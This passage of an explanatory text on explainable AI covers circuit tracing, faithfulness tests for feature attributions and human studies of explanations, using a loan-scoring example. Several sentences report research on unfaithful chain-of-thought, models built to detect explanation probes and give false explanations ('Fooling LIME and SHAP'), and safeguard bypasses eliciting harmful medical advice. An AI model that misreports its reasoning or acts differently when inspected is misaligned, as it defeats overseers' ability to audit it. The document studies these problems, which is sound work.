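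When labelling takes little effort, researchers can search for surprises. Patel and colleagues traced 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia text, had a language model choose the ten most interesting graphs, and found two worth reporting. In one, Gemma-2-2B was completing a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North". Internal features for rivers were active, although the text had not mentioned water. The model then wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead.

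Arora and colleagues automated the whole process, from tracing to description, and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B. In the Llama model, they found groups of neurons responsible for harmful medical advice that a user could obtain by bypassing its safeguards. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens of a model's written reasoning to look for mismatches between the written steps and the internal computation.

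Long inputs are still hard to trace in practice. *CodeCircuit* (2026) used a model of about 2 billion parameters on a single graphics processor and skipped every prompt longer than 550 characters. Most loan applications would be longer than that. Many studies also still rely on human judgement. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which traces models that take both images and text, human experts derive the final circuit from the graph.

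People outside the laboratories can trace some models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for tracing popular models with public weights, and a website for viewing the graphs. The software, *circuit-tracer*, also lets users change internal features and see the effect on the output. In 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues collected replications and extensions by researchers at five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

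That work takes programming skill and practice, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that even their viewer takes time to master. The work also requires a model whose weights are public, so an outsider can look at the published graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku but cannot repeat the California swap on it.

The refused applicant could probably follow a finished diagram as simple as the one for Dallas. But she could not tell whether the bank had labelled the internal features correctly, how much it had pruned away, or whether another account would fit equally well. Before the bank uses a trace to defend a refusal, an independent auditor with access to the model should repeat the interventions.

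## Testing whether an explanation is true to the model

A researcher can check an explanation of a model's decision without looking inside the model, by changing the inputs the explanation names, running the model again and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation implies. To test the explanation method itself, she can randomize the model's parameters and see whether the explanations change, or build a small model whose workings she already knows and see whether the method describes them correctly.

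### Removing features in order of importance

The most common test removes features one after another, starting with the one that the explanation ranks highest. If the ranking is right, the output changes a lot at first and little later on. On the applicant's form, removing a feature can again mean replacing her value with the average, 0:

| Feature replaced | New score | Change | Share, link broken | Share, link kept |
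|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.5 | +2 | −2 | −1.2 |
| Savings | −2 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Postcode | −2.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |

The last two columns show the two versions of her Shapley values. The version that keeps the link between income and postcode ranks postcode above savings. The test contradicts that ranking, because replacing her savings changes the score and replacing her postcode does not.

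To grade a whole ranking, researchers remove the top feature, then the top two, and so on, and average the changes:

average change = (1/n) Σ [f(x without its top k features) − f(x)]

The sum runs over k from 1 to n. For the applicant, ranking savings second gives changes of 2, 2.5 and 2.5, an average of 2.33. Ranking postcode second gives 2, 2 and 2.5, an average of 2.17. A random order would average 1.67. The two rankings score almost the same because both put income first, so the bank should look at each step as well as the average.

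Removal shows whether the output depends on the named features. The opposite test keeps those features and replaces all the others, which shows whether the named ones are enough to produce the output. Researchers call the two measures comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and an explanation can do well on one and badly on the other. Take the explanation "your income was low" at the strict bank, which refuses anyone with low income or low savings. Replacing the applicant's income doesn't reverse the refusal, because her savings are also low, but keeping her income and replacing her savings still produces a refusal. At the lenient bank, which refuses only people who are low on both, replacing either her income or her savings reverses the refusal, so the same explanation does well on comprehensiveness and badly on sufficiency.

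A removal test can show that the model responds to a feature, but not that the feature is related to the outcome. Haufe and colleagues list pixel flipping, a removal test for images, among the methods that assign importance to suppressor variables.

### Unrealistic inputs and retraining

Replacing a feature's value can create an unrealistic input, and the output may then change because the input is strange, even if the feature didn't matter. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) blanked out 90 per cent of the pixels in test images at random, and their image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. But a classifier trained from scratch on images blanked in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels still contained most of the useful information, so the first classifier had failed mainly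 because the blanked images were unlike those it was trained on.

They therefore proposed a test called remove and retrain, or ROAR:

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels in every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share, such as 30 per cent, with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered images, and repeat this five times to average out chance.
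4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The better the ranking, the further the accuracy falls.

On three image datasets, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network) did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad, did much better.

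ROAR has a serious limitation when used to explain a particular decision, because it tests a retrained model rather than the one that made the decision. Suppose the bank deleted income from its records and fitted a new formula to its old decisions. Because postcode helps predict income, the new formula would be 1.6 × postcode + savings, and it would agree with the old one for about 82 per cent of applicants. The modest loss of accuracy would understate how much the original formula relied on income. Hooker and colleagues accept that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed, so they remove features in several stages.

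Explanation methods can also score better on ROAR without becoming more faithful. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the maps that several methods produced. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. The test seems to reward removing pixels in solid blocks. On photographs of birds, the retrained model reached 71 per cent accuracy when half the pixels were hidden at random, but 28 per cent when the hidden half formed a randomly placed rectangle.

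A remedy that takes less computation is to choose the replacement values carefully. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of models that read documents. It compared ways of blanking out text, layout and images by applying each one to random parts of the input and measuring the effect on the model's performance.

### Randomising the model

An explanation of a model should change when the model does. Suppose a program explains every refusal by listing the applicant's lowest values. If the bank temporarily changed the formula to −1 × income + 0.5 × savings + 2 × postcode, her true shares would become 1, −0.25 and −2, but the program would still name her income and postcode.

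*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into two tests. One replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. The other trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise them. In both tests, the researchers compare the new explanations with the originals.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions using the network's last image-processing layer, passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using a model. Integrated gradients were harder to judge. The shape of a bird was still visible when much of the network was random, but the pattern of positive and negative shares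 no longer matched the original. Someone looking only at the picture could easily have thought the explanation was still valid.

Later researchers found that this randomization test is a poor way to rank methods. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports that a map of pure random noise gets an excellent result, because each new noise map looks different from the last. The paper also argues that a faithful explanation should sometimes stay partly the same. If the early layers ignore the surface of a lake, a network with random later layers ignores it too, so its explanation should not highlight the lake. In the paper's own removal test, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results also depend on the task, and that both guided backpropagation and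 plain gradients passed a modified version of the check.

An explanation method needs investigating before anyone uses it if its output never changes when the model's weights do. Passing this test shows only that something in the explanation depends on the weights.

### Planting the answer

Researchers rarely know the correct explanation for a real model, so some create data in which they decide which features matter. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* uses 64-pixel images. The signal that separates the two classes appears in the upper and lower left corners, and a distracting pattern appears in the upper left and upper right corners, so an explanation that gives any credit to the right half is wrong.

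The researchers trained linear classifiers on 100 such datasets and measured how often each method ranked a signal pixel above a non-signal pixel. Guessing would be right half the time. LIME stayed at about 60 per cent no matter how clear the signal became. SHAP did moderately well, and the pattern method came close to 100 per cent.

Newer benchmarks are harder. XAI-TRIS hides Tetris-like shapes in noisy images. In one version the label depends on a combination of two shapes, and in another the shapes move and rotate. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* used this benchmark and a set of brain scans with artificial lesions to test PatternLocal, a method that corrects the credit that LIME and similar tools assign to each input. PatternLocal gave less credit to unrelated pixels than the other methods did.

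But these benchmarks count a feature as correct if it is associated with the target. If repayment depends on the bank's score, postcode is associated with repayment, so a method that credited postcode would not be penalised, although the bank's formula ignores it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also notes that even a model that is highly accurate on planted data may not be using the planted features.

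Someone explaining a particular decision can avoid both problems by building a known answer into the model instead of the data. The bank can run its explanation software on the three-feature formula, where the correct shares are −2, −0.5 and 0. *XAI-Units* (2025) collects such unit tests for attribution methods. Software that passes them works on simple models but may still fail on a complicated one.

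### Changing the input slightly

Two nearly identical applicants with the same outcome should usually get nearly identical explanations. The standard measure, max-sensitivity, is

largest difference between E(x′) and E(x), over inputs x′ close to x

where E is the explanation. For the loan formula, changing any one feature by up to 0.1 changes the applicant's shares by 0.2 at most.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, estimated max-sensitivity, a measure of stability, from 20 small random changes to each input. They also measured how well the explanations reproduced the model's predictions on new cases. Among methods compared on the same model and data, the rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.04, so a method's stability gave almost no indication of its accuracy. For example, a program that tells every applicant "income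 one third, savings one third, postcode one third" is perfectly stable but can still be wrong about every decision.

An unstable explanation can still be accurate. At a bank with a strict cut-off, a tiny fall in income can turn an approval into a refusal, and the explanation should change with it. When an explanation changes sharply, the bank should therefore check whether the model's output did too. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) criticises researchers who measure stability with one method and then generalise from the result. A bank that advertises "stable explanations" should say which method it used.

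### When methods disagree

Another check is to explain the same decision with a second method and compare the results. Conflicts are common. In a practitioner study by Krishna and colleagues, 84 per cent of users had come across conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

Saifullah and colleagues found that different methods gave conflicting explanations of how a model sorted scanned documents into types such as letters and budgets. For each method, they counted how many of the most important features came from the text and how many from the image. According to a method based on the model's attention, up to 80 per cent were parts of the image. According to integrated gradients, the model relied mostly on the text. According to occlusion, which covers one part of the input at a time and records the change in output, the image mattered most, but text and layout played a moderate role.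 A developer checking whether the model judged documents by their appearance would get a different answer from each method.

Some conflicts between explanations have simple causes. Two tools may use different versions of Shapley values, or one may get the scale of the effects wrong. Selbæk and Hammer found that LIME's estimates of features' effects were often too small. When they added up these effects directly, the sums explained 54 per cent of the variation in the models' predictions, and rescaling each feature's effect raised this to 76 per cent.

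Agreement proves less than it seems to, because methods can share a fault, such as giving credit to suppressor variables.

### Explanations built to mislead

A bank that runs several methods can show the applicant whichever result suits it. A dishonest bank can also design its model to produce false explanations, as Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). Many of the altered copies that LIME and SHAP rely on look unlike any real person, and a model that can recognise these copies can treat them differently.

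Suppose the bank refuses everyone from a poor postcode, but sends any application with an odd combination of values to the original formula, which ignores postcode. Real applicants get the postcode rule. With dozens of related features, nearly all the altered copies that LIME and SHAP make would have odd combinations, so both methods would describe the formula and report that postcode had no effect. A removal test that used equally odd copies would confirm the false explanation.

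An auditor who receives only the explanations could not discover this. She would need:

- **Records of real decisions.** She should choose the cases herself, and look for people with similar incomes and savings but different postcodes. Comparing postcodes alone would not be enough, because the honest formula also refuses far more people from poor postcodes than from wealthy ones.
- **Permission to run the model on her own inputs.** These should be realistic, and the bank should not be able to tell them apart from ordinary applications.
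- **Evidence that she has the right model.** She can rerun past applications and check that the outputs match the decisions people actually received.
- **The code, if possible.** A separate step that sorts applications would probably be visible there, though it could be hard to find inside a large neural network.

### Do the tests agree with each other?

Tests of faithfulness can conflict as much as explanation methods do. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues, in which the method that ranked highest on one measure often ranked lowest on another.

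Recent results are more mixed. Saifullah and colleagues compared 13 explanation methods on four document models and eight datasets, and found that several removal-based measures ranked the methods in much the same order. Two measures, infidelity and monotonicity, did not correlate with the rest. Occlusion performed best overall, but this result calls for some caution because occlusion works by removing parts of the input and so closely resembles the tests it did well on.

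Measures can agree and still all be wrong, so Selbæk and Hammer checked them against a known answer. They took explanations of models trained on 13 real datasets and damaged them, either by adding noise or by shuffling which feature values had which effects. A good measure should score the intact explanation higher. The table shows how often each one did, where 50 per cent is chance and the last column averages three levels of noise and the shuffling:

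| Measure | Light noise | Shuffled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94% | 99.8% | 98% |
| Rebuilding the model's predictions | 93% | 99.5% | 97% |
| Max-sensitivity | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 76% | 35% | 74% |
| Sparseness | 37% | 29% | 35% |
| Complexity | 34% | 28% | 32% |

Faithfulness correlation replaces random groups of features and checks whether the output changes in line with the sum of their shares. Rebuilding, which Selbæk and Hammer proposed, adds up the effects that an explanation gives to each feature and compares the totals with the model's predictions on new cases. Infidelity is the average of

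(change predicted from the shares − actual change)²

over small random changes to the input. It usually scored the shuffled explanation as better than the intact one, probably because shuffling leaves the sizes of the shares intact. Sparseness and complexity measure only how concentrated the shares are on a few features, and noise tends to concentrate them. A bank that treated a short, tidy explanation as a sign of accuracy would therefore often pick the wrong one.

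Selbæk and Hammer point out that their experiment may have favoured the rebuilding measure, because they damaged the explanations in the same form that the measure uses.

Measures of faithfulness would sometimes disagree even if each worked perfectly. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. It argues that each measure tests the explanation as a different claim about the model, so the explainer has to decide which claim she is making.

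In the paper's lending example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to a risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, so a two-reason notice would list late payments and enquiries. But correcting either half of the pair would remove all 4 points, so the notice would give an applicant whose credit use was recorded wrongly no reason to check it. Changing one factor at a time would reveal this, but it would miss a penalty that either of two factors can trigger alone, as at the strict bank.

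*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes a standard form on which researchers record what a measure is for, what it assumes and how they validated it. If measures conflict, researchers should state which property they prioritized and why.

### A minimum set of tests

Retraining is too expensive for routine use and says little about the model that made the decision, so it fits studies that compare explanation methods. Hooker and colleagues needed 540 altered datasets, and trained five models on each. A bank that explains individual decisions should do at least the following:

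1. Write the explanation as a claim that could turn out false, such as "income and savings lowered this score, and changing the postcode would not affect it".
2. Change each feature alone, including those with a share of 0, and then change the named features together. Also keep the named features and replace the rest. Use at least two sets of realistic replacement values, such as the average applicant and one who was only just approved, and compare the results with a random ranking.
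3. Run the same software, with the same settings, on a small model with a known formula. If the weights are accessible, scramble them and check that the explanation changes.
4. Repeat the explanation with new random seeds and slightly different inputs, and report the range of results.
5. Use a second method that answers the same question. Where the two conflict, change the disputed feature and see what the model does.
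6. If the organisation has something to gain from the explanation, have an outsider repeat step 2 on real decisions that she has chosen.

If a language model wrote the reasons, hint tests and reworded questions replace step 2. The bank should not send the applicant an explanation that fails that step, even if it does well on the others.

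## Testing whether people can predict the model from an explanation

An explanation can be true to the model and still leave its reader with the wrong idea of how the model behaves. Researchers check for this by showing people explanations and then testing what they have learned. They mostly use four kinds of test, which the bank's formula can illustrate:

| Test | What the participant does | Example for the loan model |
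|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predicts the model's output for a given input | Predicts that someone with an income of 0.5 and savings of −0.8 gets the loan |
| Counterfactual simulation | Changes an input to get a chosen output | Raises the refused applicant's income to 0.25 or more |
| Stating the rule | Describes how the model decides | "Double the income, add the savings and approve any total of 0 or more" |
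| Self-report | Rates her own understanding | "I understand how the model works: 4 out of 5" |

Some researchers use "counterfactual simulation" for a different task. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses it to mean predicting the output for an altered input, the task used in the earlier tests of language models' explanations.

A person can do well on one test and badly on another. Suppose a participant wrongly believes that the bank refuses everyone whose postcode value is below 0. Because postcode is correlated with income, she would still predict about 75 per cent of the bank's decisions correctly. Her mistake would be noticed only when she had to state the rule or try to get the refused applicant approved, since changing the postcode would never work.

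In 2017, the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim sorted evaluations into three levels. Functionally grounded evaluation scores explanations with computational measures, without involving people. Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task, such as forward simulation, in which they predict a model's output. Application-grounded evaluation gives domain experts a real task. According to Baer and colleagues, most researchers stay at the first level, partly because studies with people are slow and expensive. Forward simulation cannot show whether an explanation improves real decisions, but an explanation that doesn't help people in a simple test is unlikely to help them in a harder setting.

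Early experiments with people were discouraging. Hase and Bansal (2020) had participants predict a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations, to separate what the explanations added from what people could already guess. When explanations did not help, Hase and Bansal suggested that the explanations were poor or that people could not remember all the examples. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) point out that nobody had confirmed these reasons. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran several large experiments and found that explanations could make people worse at noticing a model's mistakes.

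Colin and colleagues had people study saliency maps together with a model's outputs, then use the maps to predict its outputs for new images. Maps that scored better on computational measures of faithfulness did not reliably lead to better predictions, and on some datasets they were associated with worse ones. However, the maps also differed in appearance and complexity, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of faithfulness.

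### Explanations that are partly wrong

Baer and colleagues isolated that effect by controlling how accurate the explanations were. They generated curves of 200 points, each a random wiggle with an added peak or valley 30 points long. A simulated AI put curves with an added peak in class A and curves with an added valley in class B. The explanation was a heatmap that highlighted part of the curve. The highlighted region overlapped the part that had determined the class by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, depending on the group.

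The heatmap showed participants where to look, but not whether they would find a peak or a valley there. They still needed the heatmap, because the random wiggles contained peaks and valleys of similar size.

The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, each predicted the class of 20 curves and saw the AI's answer after each one. They then predicted 20 more without seeing the answers. Guessing would be right half the time.

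| Overlap with the true region | Participants | Average accuracy | Participants who named the real rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70 and 55 per cent overlap than at 100 per cent. Baer and colleagues could rule out a further drop of 10 points or more between 70 and 55 per cent. Their comparison of 100 and 85 per cent was inconclusive, because the data were consistent with anything from no drop to a 15-point drop.

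They suggest that explanations stop helping below a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70 per cent. The evidence for a sharp threshold is weak, because a steady decline would have produced much the same numbers. Average accuracy fell by 6.6 points in the first step and 8.1 in the second, by which point it was so close to chance that it could hardly fall further.

Even with fully correct explanations, 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80 per cent of the test curves correctly, and many of the others did little better than chance. Only 12 of the 23 could name the real rule. Nine described a different one, and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned to use the heatmap without learning the rule, and others may have been unable to put an unfamiliar pattern into words.

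Even when an explanation points to the right place, the reader still has to work out what the model does there. When asked for the AI's rule, six people who were given fully correct heatmaps described only the highlighting, not the curves.

Every group in this experiment received an explanation, so the results show how much accuracy people lose when an explanation gets worse, but not how much any explanation helped compared with none. The AI's rule was also far simpler than those of most real models.

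### Rules, weights and ranges

People can struggle even with short, readable models. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared decision trees two or three levels deep with weighted sums of three or six features. Both served as simplified explanations of a neural network that classified wines or mushrooms, and both matched its output on 90 per cent of the cases shown. The 340 online participants each did 40 forward simulations, some with the explanation on screen and some from memory, and then 40 counterfactual simulations, in which they changed one feature to reverse the network's output.

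With the tree on screen, participants correctly predicted 74.8 per cent of the wine outputs and 78.7 per cent of the mushroom outputs. Following the tree exactly would have given them 90 per cent. From memory, the tree group scored 63.9 per cent on both. People who had learned the weights did about as well from memory as with the weights on screen. On wine, they scored 72.3 per cent from memory, better than the tree group's 63.9 per cent. On mushrooms, where the features relate less linearly to the outcome, they scored only 65.6 per cent with the weights on screen.

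Counterfactual simulation was much harder. On wine, participants with weights reversed the output in 43.6 per cent of trials and those with trees in 26.8 per cent, but there was no significant difference on mushrooms. Before the main experiment, 24 students had thought aloud while doing similar tasks, and some repeated a change from an earlier trial whether or not it suited the new case. The researchers' analysis also suggests that the cut-offs in the explanations differed from the network's, so a change just large enough to cross the explanation's cut-off could leave the network's output the same.

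A bank might therefore give a rejected applicant a small decision tree, because she can reread her refusal letter. A lending officer who handles dozens of cases from memory may do better with a few weights, provided that a weighted sum describes the model well. But the experiment had no group that never saw an explanation, so the scores from memory include whatever people learned from practice alone.

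Röber and colleagues did include such a group when they tested interval counterfactuals, the ranges described earlier. Their 236 participants worked with a model that estimates Dutch house prices. One group got no explanation, and the others got SHAP values, single counterfactuals or ranges. The counterfactuals described changes that would lower the model's estimate by €50,000.

For the first 20 houses, all participants saw the model's estimate, and three of the groups also saw an explanation. Participants then guessed the true price. Only the group that saw ranges came significantly closer to it than the group with no explanation, and the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. For the next 20 houses, participants guessed both the true price and the model's estimate before seeing the estimate or any explanation. No group was significantly better than any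 other at either guess.

Röber and colleagues treat the first result as evidence that ranges improve people's understanding of the model. This is doubtful because people could see the model's estimate and could get closer to the true price just by staying close to that estimate. Predicting the model's estimate tests understanding more directly, and ranges had no detectable benefit on that task.

### How people use feature shares

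Bin Rawshan and colleagues' CoAX experiment had more encouraging results for feature attributions. The researchers divided 335 online participants into three groups, which received either no explanation, importance scores without plus or minus signs, or signed shares like the applicant's −2 and −0.5. After ten practice cases, participants predicted a model's outputs with and without the explanations on screen, then repeated all of this in a second session. In general, people who had practised with either kind of explanation predicted better than those who had never seen one, even after the explanations were removed. The size of the benefit varied between the three datasets.

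To find out how people had reached their answers, the researchers first listened to 20 students thinking aloud. They then turned each strategy into a small computer model and checked which one best fitted each online participant's answers. People who had signed shares in front of them added up the bars. People with unsigned scores used several strategies:

| Strategy with unsigned scores | Share of sessions |
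|---|---|
| Guess each feature's direction from earlier cases, then add up the scores | 37–39% |
| Ignore the explanation and watch a few features that seem to matter in general | 22–35% |
| Recall earlier cases with similar values on the highest-scoring features | 18–37% |
| Look for patterns in the scores and ignore the feature values | 3–7% |

The last strategy would fail on the loan model. Someone with an income of +1 and savings of +0.5 has the same unsigned scores as the refused applicant, 2 and 0.5, but gets the loan. About 14 per cent of participants answered in a way that looked most like random guessing, and the researchers left them out of this part of the analysis.

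Signed shares also reveal the model's decision, since anyone who adds up −2, −0.5 and 0 can predict a refusal without knowing anything about the formula. Forward simulation with signed shares on screen is therefore largely a test of addition. When the researchers removed them, only 32 to 65 per cent of people kept using sums, depending on the dataset. The heatmaps in Baer and colleagues' experiment avoided this problem because they did not reveal the class.

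### Explanations written by language models

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested the second form of counterfactual simulation. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, which was presented as a robot's. They then predicted its answer to an altered question, with or without seeing its explanation of the first answer. The explanations made people's predictions more accurate. They also improved the accuracy of language models doing the same task, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, which could already predict more of the answers without them.

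Other researchers have used language models in place of people and obtained conflicting results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' behaviour is easier to predict with their explanations of their own answers than without them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that ordinary models' explanations gave no such benefit to any of the five language models that read them. After the ordinary models were trained to explain themselves, they wrote confident, specific explanations that were often wrong. These helped the weaker readers but misled the stronger ones. A bank could use a language model to screen out useless explanations cheaply, but it would still have to test the rest on people.

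### Felt and demonstrated understanding

People's ratings of their own understanding are a poor substitute for such a test. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 59 per cent of participants with fully correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but so did 40 and 37 per cent in the two groups that barely beat guessing. The ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 when the heatmaps were fully correct, and most of these correlations fell to around zero in the other groups. Self-ratings were therefore least informative when the explanations were wrong, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

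In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 participants to choose the best ages for hypothetical people to start claiming an American state pension. In practice rounds, one group got no explanations, one got useful ones and one got empty ones that added no new information. All three groups then did ten more cases without help, with a bonus for accuracy. People who had received useful explanations earned more than either of the other groups, and those who had received empty ones did no better than those who had received none. Yet participants rated the useful and the empty explanations as equally satisfying. They were learning about pensions rather than an AI model, but a bank that surveyed applicants about their refusal letters could likewise mistake empty explanations for useful ones.

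Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, asked people to rate their understanding and trust, but did not test whether they could predict the models better. The study showed 128 people charts from methods such as SHAP and LIME, with and without text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. On a five-point scale, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 with the text, and trust in the prediction rose by 0.26. One of the texts mentioned that heatmaps had raised factory inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent, which may be a reason to trust the system but doesn't explain how it works.

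### Reading more into an explanation than it supports

People also draw conclusions that an explanation cannot support. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without machine learning training about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The interviewees saw three explanations of one decision: feature shares, a counterfactual, and curves showing how the score would change as a single feature varied.

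The participants mostly read the displayed information correctly. When they wanted information that an explanation did not contain, they usually failed to notice it was missing and filled the gap with assumptions. Four thought a feature's negative share showed which way to change the feature, but shares alone cannot establish that. Seven thought the features in the counterfactual must be the most important ones. If the bank told the refused applicant only that 2.5 more in savings would have got her the loan, she might likewise conclude that savings mattered most, although income took off four times as many points. Seeing all three explanations together did not reliably correct these mistakes, because people took any apparent agreement between the explanations as confirmation.

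Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online. Each person answered ten questions about an explanation, six of which could not be answered from it. Every question had the option "cannot tell from this explanation". People who saw only feature shares and a short note about them got 67.6 per cent of the answerable questions right, but recognised just 28.7 per cent of the unanswerable ones. For the curves, they recognised 16.4 per cent.

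Other participants first used a chatbot that pointed out when an explanation could not answer their question and then showed them an explanation that could. Tested later without the chatbot, they recognised 65.7 per cent of the unanswerable questions about shares and 60.6 per cent of those about curves. They also did better on the answerable questions, so they had not just learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. However, they spent about six minutes longer on the study than the first group, and some of the gain may come from the extra time. A version of the chatbot that pointed out the limits but did not show a second explanation helped less.

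### Running a test

A bank that wants to know whether its refusal letters help people understand its formula could do the following:

1. Choose a task that matches what readers will do. Applicants who will act on the letter should try to get a refused person approved by changing an input. Lending officers who need to notice odd outputs should predict outputs from memory. Both should also state the rule and answer some questions that the letter cannot settle, with "cannot tell" as an option.
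2. Use materials on which prior knowledge cannot help. People expect banks to prefer high incomes, so they could predict many refusals without reading anything. The bank can call the features A, B and C and the outcomes Type 1 and Type 2, and make the weight of A negative. If the letter works in this form, the bank should repeat the test with the real wording and real applicants, whose expectations may help or mislead them.
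3. Assign people at random to three groups. One gets the explanation, one gets none and one gets an empty one, such as "The system calculated a score from your details, and it was too low". All three groups should practise on the same cases and see the same outputs.
4. Withhold the outputs during the test, along with anything that reveals them, such as signed shares for the test cases.
5. Pick cases that separate the true rule from likely mistakes. If postcode points to the wrong decision in half of them, a participant who relies on postcode will score 50 per cent instead of 75.
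6. Pay a bonus for accuracy, and report how many people failed any comprehension check. In their comparison of rules and weights, Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300 people this way and kept 340. A bank cannot exclude applicants who find its letters confusing.

The number of participants depends on how small a difference the bank wants to detect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it with a one-sided test at the usual 5 per cent level, a standard approximation is

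people per group = 6.2 × (s₁² + s₂²) ÷ d²

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of accuracy in the two groups and d is the difference in average accuracy. Baer and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of 0.173, so 50 people per group were enough to detect a difference of 8.6 percentage points. In the event, the standard deviations were 0.237 in the group with fully correct heatmaps and 0.179 in the 85 per cent group. With that much spread, it would take about 125 people per group to detect the 6.6-point difference between them.

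The spread was large because the explanations worked well for some people and hardly at all for others. The bank should therefore measure the spread in a small pilot before choosing the sample size, and publish the full range of scores as well as the average.

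## Testing whether explanations improve people's decisions

A lending officer could predict every output of the bank's formula and still make bad loans. In the earlier example, where repayment depends partly on luck, the formula correctly predicts whether an applicant will repay 66.7 per cent of the time. An officer who always follows it will be right just as often. To do better, she has to recognise when the formula is wrong, and forward simulation doesn't test that.

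Researchers also study reliance, meaning how much people follow a system's advice. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Reliance is appropriate when people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. An explanation that makes people follow more advice, whether right or wrong, will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance, so studies need to report both.

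In a typical experiment, one group decides alone, a second sees the AI's answer, and a third sees the answer with an explanation. Only a comparison of the last two groups shows what the explanation adds.

### The average effect

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. All of them measured how often people classified cases correctly. Haag excluded studies in which people had to predict the model's output. He measured each effect with Hedges' g:

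g = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) ÷ s × (1 − 3 ÷ (4N − 9))

Here s is the standard deviation of accuracy among participants, and N is the number of participants. The last factor corrects for small samples and is close to 1 in large ones.

| Comparison | Participants | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with explanations against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
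| Advice with explanations against advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | Not given | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

If lending officers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 would be about 5 points and an effect of 0.09 less than 1 point, so most of the benefit in the first row must come from the advice. If accuracy were also normally distributed, an effect of 0.09 would mean that an officer who saw explanations was more accurate than one who saw only the advice about 52.5 per cent of the time. By the previous section's formula, which assumes a one-sided test, a study would need roughly 1,500 people per group to detect this effect, or about 1,900 with the more usual two-sided test.

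Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag used a standard checklist to rate each study's risk of bias. A study gets a worse rating if, for example, it doesn't report how it assigned people to groups or it drops participants afterwards. The effect was 0.05 in the studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in the four with a high risk. Without those four, the average was 0.07 and no longer statistically significant.

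The results also vary between studies. Haag estimates that half of the variation in the comparison with advice alone reflects real differences rather than chance. Most of that variation came from five extreme comparisons, and removing them hardly changed the average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier review of nine articles, found an average effect of 0.07 over advice alone. It estimated that the true effect in a new study could lie between −0.59 and 0.74, so explanations could substantially help or harm decisions, depending on the setting.

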